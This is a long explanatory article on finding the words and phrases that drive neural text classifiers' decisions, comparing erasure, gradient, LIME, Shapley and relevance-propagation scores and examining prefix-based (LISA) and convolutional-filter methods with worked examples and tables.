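# Finding the Phrases That Drive a Neural Text Classifier's Decisions

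## What does it mean for a phrase to explain a classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Classifiers separate spam from ordinary mail, sort reviews into positive and negative, and file news articles by topic. The accurate ones are mostly neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large collection of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a text received a particular label. Researchers have therefore built methods that pick out the words or short phrases in the text on which the label depended. For example, if a classifier labels a film review "negative", the method might point to "not good".

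The difficulty is in the word "depended". It has several reasonable readings, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same word.

### From words to a label

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each: a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that stands for the token. The layers of the network combine these vectors into one raw score per class, which practitioners call a logit. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

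$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. A review that scores 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the label is the more probable class.

A word can raise the probability of "negative" just by lowering the raw score of "positive", because every class appears in the denominator. For that reason *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining transformers, explains raw scores by default. The choice can change which words seem most influential. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ranked the words of 120 prompts by their influence on a single output token, first using the token's raw score, or logit, and then its probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean the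 same order. Nguyen tested a model that writes answers, which raises further questions about what counts as "the output", whereas a classifier has only one output to explain.

Research on deciding phrases covers three kinds of network. A convolutional network slides small detectors, called filters, along the text, and each filter computes a number from every window of a few adjacent words. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's largest number across the text, and the network computes the class scores from those maxima. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order, updating a single vector called the hidden state, from which a final layer computes the class scores. The best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A transformer recomputes every token's vector at each layer as a weighted mixture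 of the vectors of the tokens around it, an operation called self-attention. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes encoder-only transformers such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a token, from decoder-only ones such as GPT-4, which use only the words before it.

In a convolutional network, the words in a filter's window are a candidate phrase. Recurrent networks and transformers have no such window, so methods for explaining them usually derive phrases from scores for single words.

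### One decision or a whole class, one run of words or several

An explanation can concern one decision or the classifier's general behaviour towards a class, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but their explanation of its decision on one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model, but the point also applies to neural classifiers.

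That finding concerned a single post, but it was alarming because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it. This count shows only why a classifier would learn to use the word. Finding out how often the word decides a label would require explanations of many posts, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter a great deal in one text but hardly at all across the whole collection, or the reverse.

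Explanations also differ in whether their words are adjacent. "Not good" is an unbroken phrase that one can search for in other texts, but in many sentences the relevant words are separated. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, discuss a film review which holds that "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence". The sentence is positive because "makes up for" offsets "lacks", four words earlier. A method that returns only unbroken phrases must either include the filler between these parts or lose half of the construction. A rationale, meaning any set of words offered as the grounds for a decision, can include both parts and skip the rest; some methods define it as a set that is sufficient by itself to reproduce the label. However, a scattered combination rarely recurs in exactly the same form, so it is poorly suited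 to describing a whole class.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) similarly sorts highlighted explanations into single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. In one example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both, and a list of separately scored words can't show that match.

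### Scoring a single word

Most phrase methods begin with a salience score for each word, which measures how far the word moved the classifier towards a class. A positive score means that the word counted towards the class, and a negative one that it counted against. We write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output for that class on the text $x$, which can be a probability or a raw score.

**Erasure** is the most direct. Remove word $i$, or mask it with a neutral stand-in, run the classifier again, and take the difference:

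$$E_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$$

Li and colleagues used a version of this that measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They applied it to three recurrent networks trained on sentences from film reviews. Erasing "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, so the stronger model relied far more on this obviously positive word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which the dataset labels strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the LSTM did better without it. The LSTM had evidently learned to treat "bonehead" as an insult even when a reviewer meant it kindly.

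**Gradient times input** replaces the removal with a slope. The gradient says how fast the output changes as the word's vector changes by a tiny amount, and multiplying it by the vector itself gives an estimate of what the whole word contributed:

$$G_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores for all the words, so the method takes very little computation.

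The gradient can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise, even though it alone produced it. The same problem often occurs when a classifier gives its label a probability near 1, because that probability has little room left to increase.

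**Integrated gradients**, the remedy in the same paper, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a blank starting point $x'$ to the actual text:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word vector is all zeros. The scores of all the words add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. As expected, "how many" pointed to a number, and so did "total number". The method also picked out "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which looks like another shortcut.

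**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the classifier as a sealed box. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple additive rule to the results:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if a copy keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and the user chooses how quickly it decreases as copies differ more. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the rule short enough to read. The fitted weight $w_i$ is word $i$'s score. LIME therefore describes a local surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier that is accurate only near the original text.

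**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a general tool for explaining classifiers. Start with none of the words and put them back one at a time in random order; the Shapley value of a word is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives. As a formula, with $N$ the set of all $n$ words and $S$ any set of words already in place:

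$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset of the words. A twenty-word sentence has over a million subsets, so practical versions use samples.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, a missing word gets zero, and a word's score does not go down if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They also found the weights $\pi(z)$ under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. Those weights are largest for copies of the sentence that keep almost all of the words or almost none, whereas LIME as first published gives large weights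 only to copies close to the full text. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they weight the altered copies.

**Relevance propagation** works backwards through the network, distributing the class score from the output layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same at every layer. At a max-pooling step, the winning window receives the whole amount. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply the technique to text, using a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They compared it with squared gradients, which can never be negative. In a post about space, "ride" received strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles, while squared gradients mildly highlighted the word without showing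 that it was evidence against those topics.

These methods are all still in daily use. The library by Poché and colleagues offers ten scoring methods for current transformers, including erasure (listed as "occlusion"), LIME, integrated gradients and a Shapley approximation. It scores whole words by default because word pieces are hard for people to interpret.

### "The plot was not good"

These scores can differ widely, as they do for the contribution of "good" to the label "negative" in this invented example. Suppose that a classifier gives "the plot was not good" a probability of 0.88 of being negative. With both "not" and "good" masked, the probability is 0.50. With only "good" masked it is 0.65, and with only "not" masked it is 0.08. The other words have no effect.

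| Score | What it compares | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | the full sentence with and without the word | +0.80 | +0.23 | 1.03 |
| Addition to the empty text | the word alone and no word at all | +0.15 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Shapley value | the average over both orders of arrival | +0.475 | −0.095 | 0.38 |
| LIME, one choice of weights | the best additive fit near the sentence | +0.67 | +0.10 | 0.77 |

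Erasing "good" from the full sentence lowers the probability of a negative review from 0.88 to 0.65, so "good" scores +0.23 and counts as evidence for a negative review. This is correct because "not" negates "good" in this sentence. Adding "good" to the empty text lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.08, a score of −0.42, which is also correct because "good" by itself is praise. The Shapley value is the average of the two scores, −0.095. The Shapley values of both words add up to 0.38, exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.88, while their erasure scores add up to much more because each score includes the same joint effect.

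The LIME row uses weights of 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for each version with one word masked and 0.1 for the version with both masked. If all four versions have equal weight, the score of "good" becomes −0.095. The score rises to +0.23 as the weight of the version with both words masked shrinks towards zero. The choice of weights therefore determines whether "good" appears as evidence for or against the label, and few readers of a highlighted text will hear about that choice.

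The gradient scores depend on what the classifier does between these four points, which the example doesn't specify. If each word's strength were scaled smoothly from 0 to 1 and the probability changed in the simplest way consistent with the four points, gradient times input would agree with erasure, and integrated gradients would agree with the Shapley value. Real networks need not behave this way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

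Each of these scores is correct for its own comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product of two numbers, where changing only the baseline moves the credit from an even split to just one factor. The survey concludes that every scoring method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should publish the assumptions too.

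The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared explanation methods on an LSTM that sorts news articles. Word rankings from KernelSHAP, which approximates the Shapley value by sampling, had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 with those from other methods, while LIME's had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. Some of that gap may be sampling error, which grows with the number of words, so the figures do not measure only the conflict of definitions seen in the invented sentence.

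In the invented sentence, though, the scores for "good" disagree because the two words interact. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.65, which is the size of the interaction, the part of the words' joint effect that is left over after adding up their separate effects. If it were zero, every row of the table would be the same. Treating "not good" as a single unit removes the disagreement, because masking the phrase lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, a contribution of +0.38 regardless of order. This is the best argument for looking for phrases.

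### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation of a classifier's decision can convince readers and still be false. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that people who mention the plot are usually complaining, and it labels the sentence negative because of the word "plot". Any reader would still accept "not good" as the reason for the label, even though this classifier didn't rely on that phrase.

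*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Ribeiro and colleagues could tell something was wrong because "Posting" was an implausible reason for calling a text atheist, and a method tuned to produce explanations that please readers would have hidden the word.

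Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because it makes the prediction seem more credible than it should. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot assess an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, a point that many evaluations ignored. People who need the explanation do not know how the model reached its label, so they can only report whether the explanation sounds right.

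Explanations can also help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun therefore treats usefulness to people as a third quality, separate from the other two.

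Tests of faithfulness therefore have to run the classifier, for instance by masking the highlighted words and recording how the output changes. An explanation of a few words leaves out most of what a network computes, so for nearly any method someone can find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of expecting a plain yes or no. The two scores for "good", +0.23 and −0.42, both accurately describe what the classifier does, so a reader can check a highlighted "good" only if the explanation specifies which versions of the sentence the score compares.

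## Can the deciding phrase be found by feeding in the text word by word?

The easiest way to make altered versions of a sentence is to take its openings: the first word, the first two words, and so on up to the full text. In *LISA*, Gupta and Schütze (2018) ran a recurrent network on every opening of a sentence and recorded the probability of the correct class each time. LISA stands for "layer-wise semantic accumulation", their term for this running record, where a "layer" is a step along the sentence. They then took the deciding phrase from the point where the probability first reached a threshold, a method they call example2pattern.

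### The network and its task

The classifier receives a sentence with two marked nouns and chooses the relation that the sentence expresses between them, such as cause and effect. Most of the data came from SemEval-2010 Task 8, a public competition with 8,000 training sentences and 2,717 test sentences. Its 19 classes are nine relations, each in two directions, plus "other". The direction distinguishes "demolition was the cause of terror", which names the cause first, from "damage caused by the bombing", which names it second. Gupta and Schütze also used the classes for a person's place of birth and spouse, two of the 24 in a dataset from the TAC slot-filling task.

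Four markers, written here as START-1, END-1, START-2 and END-2, show where the two nouns begin and end. The network treats the markers as ordinary words.

The network is the one that Vu, Adel and colleagues presented in *Combining Recurrent and Convolutional Neural Networks for Relation Classification* (2016). A forward pass processes the words from left to right, and a backward pass, with weights of its own, processes them in reverse. A third chain of states adds the two together at each step and mixes in its own previous state:

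$$h^f_t = \sigma\bigl(U_f w_t + W_f h^f_{t-1}\bigr), \qquad h_t = \sigma\bigl(h^f_t + h^b_t + W h_{t-1}\bigr)$$

Here $w_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h^f_t$ and $h^b_t$ are the forward and backward states, and $h_t$ is the combined state. The matrices $U_f$, $W_f$ and $W$ hold learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The link through $W$ carries every intermediate state into the final decision. When Vu and colleagues added this link, the network's F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed relations and false alarms, rose from 74.2 to 78.4. A new training objective and longer word vectors raised it to 82.5.

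The input $w_t$ consists of a word's vector joined to those of its two neighbours, so at the word "of" the network receives "cause of START-2". Vu and colleagues got better results with this input than with single words. They computed a label only after the whole sentence.

Their training objective was a ranking loss, which works on the raw scores and not on the softmax probabilities:

$$L = \log\bigl(1+e^{2(2.5-s_y)}\bigr)+\log\bigl(1+e^{2(0.5+s_c)}\bigr)$$

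The loss is small when the raw score $s_y$ of the true class is well above 2.5 and the score $s_c$ of the strongest wrong class is well below −0.5.

### From probabilities to a pattern

Gupta and Schütze then apply softmax to this trained network after all. For a prefix $S_{\le k}$, the first $k$ positions of the sentence, the probability of relation $R$ is

$$P(R \mid S_{\le k}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_k + b)_R$$

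where $W_o$ and $b$ are the weights of the output layer. The network starts afresh on each prefix, so the backward pass begins at the cut. The algorithm takes a sentence, its correct relation $R$, a threshold $\tau$ and a phrase length $N$ of 3, 5 or 7, and proceeds as follows:

1. For every position $k$, form the n-gram centred on word $k$, with $(N-1)/2$ neighbours on each side. Vectors of zeros fill the gaps at the ends of the sentence.
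2. Starting with $k=1$, string together the n-grams for positions 1 to $k$.
3. Run the network on that string and compute the probability of $R$.
4. If the probability is at least $\tau$, return the n-gram centred on word $k$ and stop.
5. Otherwise, add the next position and repeat.

A sentence that never reaches the threshold yields no pattern. Their main example is "demolition was the cause of terror", which they cut out of a longer sentence in the dataset. The probability of cause-effect develops like this:

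| Newest position | Probability | Rise | 3-gram centred there |
|---|---|---|---|
| START-1 | 0.10 | | (blank) START-1 demolition |
| demolition | 0.25 | 0.15 | START-1 demolition END-1 |
| END-1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | demolition END-1 was |
| was | 0.30 | 0.01 | END-1 was the |
| the | 0.35 | 0.05 | was the cause |
| cause | 0.39 | 0.04 | the cause of |
| of | 0.77 | 0.38 | cause of START-2 |
| START-2 | 0.98 | 0.21 | of START-2 terror |
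| terror | 1.00 | 0.02 | START-2 terror END-2 |
| END-2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | terror END-2 (blank) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the search stops at "of" and returns "cause of START-2". With a threshold of 0.8, it would continue one more step and return "of START-2 terror", which lacks "cause", the only word in the sentence that names the relation.

### The patterns they found

Gupta and Schütze list patterns for seven of the 18 directed relations. These are typical:

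| Relation, in order of the nouns | 3 words | 5 words | 7 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause, effect | leading causes of | the main causes of START-2 | is one of the leading causes of |
| effect, cause | arose from an | END-1 are caused by the | that has been caused by the START-2 |
| content, container | hidden in a | is hidden in a START-2 | END-1 was inside a START-2 box END-2 |
| product, producer | END-1 created by | was written by a START-2 | temple END-1 has been built by START-2 |
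| component, whole | part of the | is a basic element of | are core components of the START-2 solutions |
| entity, destination | moved into the | have been moving into the | END-1 have been released back into the |
| instrument, user | used by START-2 | END-1 are used by START-2 | cigarettes END-1 are used by START-2 women |

The examples given for the slot-filling data are all 3-grams, including "a native of" and "born in START-2" for place of birth and "marriages to" for spouse.

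A person would have chosen most of these phrases too. The longer ones include incidental words from single sentences, such as the temple and the cigarettes, and are less likely to recur in other sentences. Gupta and Schütze observe that short patterns mostly define the content-container and instrument relations, while entity-destination needs longer ones, but they give no counts. The phrase length also sets the width of the network's input, so each length needs a separately trained network, and differences between the columns may come from differences between the networks.

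They chose the threshold by eye, trying 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and keeping 0.5 because it gave "the most salient and interpretable patterns". This selects for plausibility, which doesn't test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The choice makes no difference in the demolition sentence, because all four thresholds fall between 0.39 and 0.77, but it matters in "person was born in location". There, the probability of the place-of-birth class is 0.59 at "in", so a threshold of 0.6 would have missed "born in START-2".

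Nor does 0.5 have a natural meaning for this network. Suppose a sentence just meets both targets of the ranking loss, with the true class at 2.5 and the 18 others at −0.5. Softmax turns those scores into a probability of 0.53 for the true class. With fewer classes the same scores would give a much higher probability. In a two-class task the rule can break down altogether, because the probability may stand near 0.5 before any evidence has arrived, and the search would then stop at the first word. Gupta and Schütze hoped to extend the method to sentiment analysis, which often has just two classes. A threshold for that task would have to depend on where the probability starts. (Rules for choosing cut-offs are a subject of their own.)

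### Does the phrase at the crossing deserve the credit?

Gupta and Schütze describe salient patterns as the places where the probability suddenly peaks. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, a report on the workshop where LISA appeared, also say that steep changes in the score mark the salient words. But the algorithm returns the first position where the probability reaches the threshold, which may not be where it rises most. If the probability went 0.10, 0.48, 0.51, 0.95 and the threshold were 0.5, the algorithm would return the phrase at the third position, which added only 0.03, even though the second and fourth positions added 0.38 and 0.44. In the demolition sentence, the algorithm returns the position with the largest rise at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.8. This is easy to fix by returning the position with the largest rise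 or printing all the rises, since they are already in the record.

The lookahead in the input causes a subtler error. Each step's input includes the next word, so the network had already received "of" at the step labelled "cause", when the probability was still 0.39. The new token at the step labelled "of" was START-2, which marks that the second noun comes next. Gupta and Schütze credit the rise of 0.38 to "of" and conclude that prepositions combined with verbs are key features. Their numbers are equally consistent with START-2 causing the rise by signalling that a noun followed directly. The word "of" also moved to the centre of its window at that step, which may also have had an effect, and the recorded probabilities are not enough to separate the two.

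Another example shows the shift. For "damage caused by the bombing", the method returns "damage END-1 caused". The centre of that 3-gram is END-1, so the probability passed 0.5 at a punctuation-like marker, before the search had formally reached "caused". The phrase contains the right word only because the window extends one place to the right of its centre, or three places with 7-grams. Anyone who repeats the analysis can correct for this without extra computation by assigning each rise in probability to the word that entered the input at that step.

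The method also credits the returned phrase with the effect of everything before it. The network reached a probability of 0.77 after reading the whole opening, including "demolition", which alone had raised the probability by 0.15. Nobody ran the network on just "cause of START-2", so we don't know whether the phrase is sufficient. Masking the rest of the sentence would test this, and masking only the phrase would test whether it is necessary. Gupta and Schütze suggest corrupting the patterns as future work but report neither test, and Alishahi and colleagues describe their analysis of the n-grams as qualitative.

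Another limit is that Gupta and Schütze extract patterns only from sentences that the network classified correctly, and they picked high-scoring sentences for the worked examples. People usually want an explanation most when the label is wrong. This is trivial to fix by tracking the probability of the label the network chose, whether or not that label was correct.

### One order out of many

Word order is a harder problem. In the earlier example, "the plot was not good", the word "good" counted for or against the label "negative" depending on whether "not" was already in place. A prefix score uses only the order in which the words appear in the text. Averaging over more orders would remove this dependence but require many more runs. The method would then approximate the Shapley value.

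The search also ignores everything after the first crossing, because it stops there. In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) illustrate their work on prefixes with a review that begins "A touching movie" and later praises the "wonderful acting". If the probability of "positive" crossed the threshold at "touching", the search would stop before reaching "wonderful acting", even if either phrase was enough by itself.

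Later words can also lower the probability of the class. In the place-of-birth sentence, it dropped from 0.59 to 0.52 after "in". That was still above the 0.5 threshold, but in another sentence the probability could rise above the threshold, fall below it, and rise again because of a different phrase near the end. The algorithm would then return the first phrase, although the final label depended on the second. One could instead use the last upward crossing, after which the probability stays above the threshold to the end. Running the search from the right as well would help, since a phrase found in both directions is less likely to have been chosen because of the reading order.

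Ignoring the rest of the text is correct for one kind of classifier, the kind that stops reading once it has chosen a label. In *JUMPER*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2018) trained a network that processes a text clause by clause and may commit to a label at any point, but cannot change it afterwards. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final labels without specifying where the network should commit. The network skipped 33 to 41% of the text, depending on the task, with accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers. Text that such a network did not read cannot have influenced the label, so the deciding words must lie before the stopping point.

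Liu and colleagues also ran a numerical check of the kind *LISA* lacks. In 400 Chinese texts about occupational injuries, they marked the clause that stated the level of injury. They then took a network with the same design but ordinary training on whole texts, and recorded the first clause at which it predicted anything other than "none", which is effectively a first-crossing rule. Among the correctly classified texts, this method found the marked clause 98.18% of the time, compared with 100% for the network trained to stop.

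The rule did well, but the problem was easy. The texts had about five clauses each, and one clause usually contained all the information. Choosing among five clauses is also much coarser than finding a 3-gram. Agreement with a human annotator is again only evidence that the explanation is plausible, though when a clause states the level of injury outright, the network is unlikely to have used anything else.

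### Unfinished sentences

Vu and colleagues designed their network to produce a label at the end of a complete sentence, and that training doesn't make its output meaningful for a prefix such as "demolition was the". A low probability at "cause" could mean that the word is weak evidence, or that the network handles prefixes badly.

Maystre and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in transformers. They trained decoder-only models with 125 million parameters on four datasets. One version learned from full texts only, the usual practice. Another learned to predict the label from every prefix. They then tested both on the first four tokens of new texts and on the full texts:

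| Accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest class | Full-text training, 4 tokens | Prefix training, 4 tokens | Full-text training, all tokens | Prefix training, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 25.0 | 54.4 | 81.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 33.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| OHSUMED (medical topics) | 16.0 | 16.7 | 33.7 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 56.6 | 64.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

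On two of the datasets, the conventionally trained model did hardly better than a fixed guess when given only the first four tokens, even though the prefix-trained model's results show that those tokens contain usable information. Prefix scores from the conventional model would have placed the deciding words too late because it had not learned to interpret short inputs. *LISA* used a different network and much shorter texts, so the size of the error there is unknown.

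The training method behind the better figures also gives a rise in probability a clearer meaning. Maystre and colleagues start from a property that any well-calibrated classifier of prefixes must have:

$$p(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x_{\le t+1})\,\bigr]$$

The probability of label $y$ after $t$ tokens equals its probability after one more token, averaged over all possible next tokens. Their loss therefore trains each prediction to agree with slightly later ones, and only the last prediction is trained directly on the true label. In a classifier with this property, a predictable token changes the probability very little. By that standard, the rise at "of" in the demolition sentence looks suspicious. After "demolition was the cause of", a second noun is close to inevitable, so a consistent classifier would have raised the probability of cause-effect earlier, around "cause".

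Training on prefixes fixes the classifier's problem with half-sentences without reducing accuracy, but it only helps someone who is still building the classifier. Retraining a classifier that is already in use produces a different classifier, whose deciding phrases may not be the same. For an existing classifier, it is better to mask the words that have not yet been fed in, which at least preserves the sentence's length and word positions. Some methods for LSTMs avoid fragments entirely by splitting the final output into a contribution from each word.

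In decoder-only transformers, prefix scores also take very little compute, because a single run over the text gives the prediction for every prefix. An encoder such as BERT has to be rerun for each prefix, because new words change the vectors of earlier ones. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) reran BERT after each word and measured how far the earlier words' vectors moved, using cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On average, the next word moved a vector by 0.34 to 0.39, and the word after that moved it by only 0.09 to 0.12. The paper mainly studies sentences like "This is the public service", where "public" looks like a noun until "service" turns it into a modifier, but these averages come from control sentences in which no major reinterpretation was expected.

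The newest word in a prefix therefore has the least settled representation, and a prefix method centres its phrase on that word. *Towards Incremental Transformers* (2021) examines a delay, in which the system waits for some of the following words before producing an output. The 3-gram input in *LISA* amounts to a delay of one word. This makes it harder to tell which word caused a rise, but the network does not have to interpret "public" before it receives "service".

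## Which phrases do the filters of a convolutional network respond to?

A convolutional classifier makes the search through openings unnecessary. It scores every short run of words and keeps only the highest scores, so anyone with access to the network can look up which phrases produced them. It is harder to tell which of those phrases affected the label.

### From windows to a label

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the design that most of this research uses, with a single convolutional layer. Let $x_i$ be the vector of word $i$, and let $a_j$ be the weights of filter $j$, which spans $n$ words. The network computes

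$$F_{ij} = [x_i; \dots; x_{i+n-1}]\cdot a_j, \qquad m_j = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_i F_{ij}\bigr), \qquad s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}\,m_j$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the filter's score for the n-gram that starts at word $i$, and the pooled value $m_j$ is the highest of these scores, or zero if they are all negative. The final layer multiplies each pooled value by a learned weight $W_{cj}$ and adds up the products to get the raw score of class $c$. Most networks combine filters of several widths, such as two, three and four words.

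Apart from ties, each pooled value $m_j$ comes from one n-gram and adds $W_{cj}m_j$ to the raw score of class $c$. A network with 50 filters therefore bases its label on at most 50 n-grams, however long the text is. Changing a word outside those n-grams changes the scores only if it creates an n-gram that gives some filter a higher value than its current maximum.

Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) summed up the usual view that each filter in these networks learns to identify informative n-grams and pooling picks out the most salient information. Explanations based on this view only listed the n-grams that pooling selected. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined this view using small networks that classified reviews of films, electronics and businesses as positive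 or negative. It found that many of the selected n-grams hardly matter to the classification, and that a single filter can respond to quite different kinds of phrase.

### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Max-pooling selects each filter's highest-scoring n-gram, however low the score, so even a filter that responds to complaints returns an n-gram from a glowing review. Jacovi and colleagues ran a network with ten filters on a review of a product that "fits perfectly" and is "very well made". Six of the filters counted towards "negative", and the n-gram selected for one of them was "good protection". The n-grams for these six filters scored between 0.9 and 2.1, while three of the four positive filters had n-grams that scored above 4.

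Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram deliberate if its filter scored it highly, and accidental if it survived only because nothing else scored higher. To separate the two, they set a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to the class $c_j$ for which its weight $W_{cj}$ is largest. Then they run the network on many texts and compute the purity of each possible threshold $t$:

$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } m_j \ge t \text{ that the network labels } c_j}{\text{number of texts with } m_j \ge t}$$

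The filter's threshold is the lowest value at which purity is high enough, and a purity of 0.75 worked well in their experiments. Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 on six texts, and the network labels the first, second and fourth positive. At a threshold of 1.2, four texts remain and three of them are positive, so purity is 0.75. At 0.6, purity falls to three out of five, so the threshold is set at 1.2.

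To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On the film reviews, thresholds set at a purity of 0.75 removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter was nearly useless, since its threshold removed 99.99% of its values with no loss of accuracy.

An explanation can thus leave out almost half of the traced n-grams and still describe a network that works as well as the original. But Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision, and the formula for $s_c$ supports their objection. Since accuracy changed, discarding these n-grams must have changed the labels of some texts. The number of changed labels would show how often this happens, but Jacovi and colleagues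 measured only accuracy. For a single decision, it seems safer to give each n-gram's contribution, $W_{cj}m_j$, as well as whether it passed the threshold.

Purity also depends on how often the network predicts the filter's class. If the network labels 80% of all texts positive, a positive filter that produces random numbers has a purity of about 0.8 even without a threshold. When a network has more filters, each one agrees less closely with the final label, so the same purity level discards more n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues advise choosing the level separately for each model and dataset.

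### Several kinds of phrase in one filter

A filter's score for an n-gram is a sum with one term per word:

$$F_{ij} = x_i\cdot a_j^{(1)} + x_{i+1}\cdot a_j^{(2)} + \dots + x_{i+n-1}\cdot a_j^{(n)}$$

Jacovi and colleagues call the word positions slots, and $a_j^{(1)}$ is the part of the filter that applies to the first slot. For one filter trained on electronics reviews, the highest-scoring n-gram in the data was "still working perfect". Its words scored 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, for a total of 6.42. Choosing the best word for each slot separately gives "saves delight invaluable", which would score 9.0. Across the network's filters, the best n-gram in the data scored on average 30% less than the best possible one.

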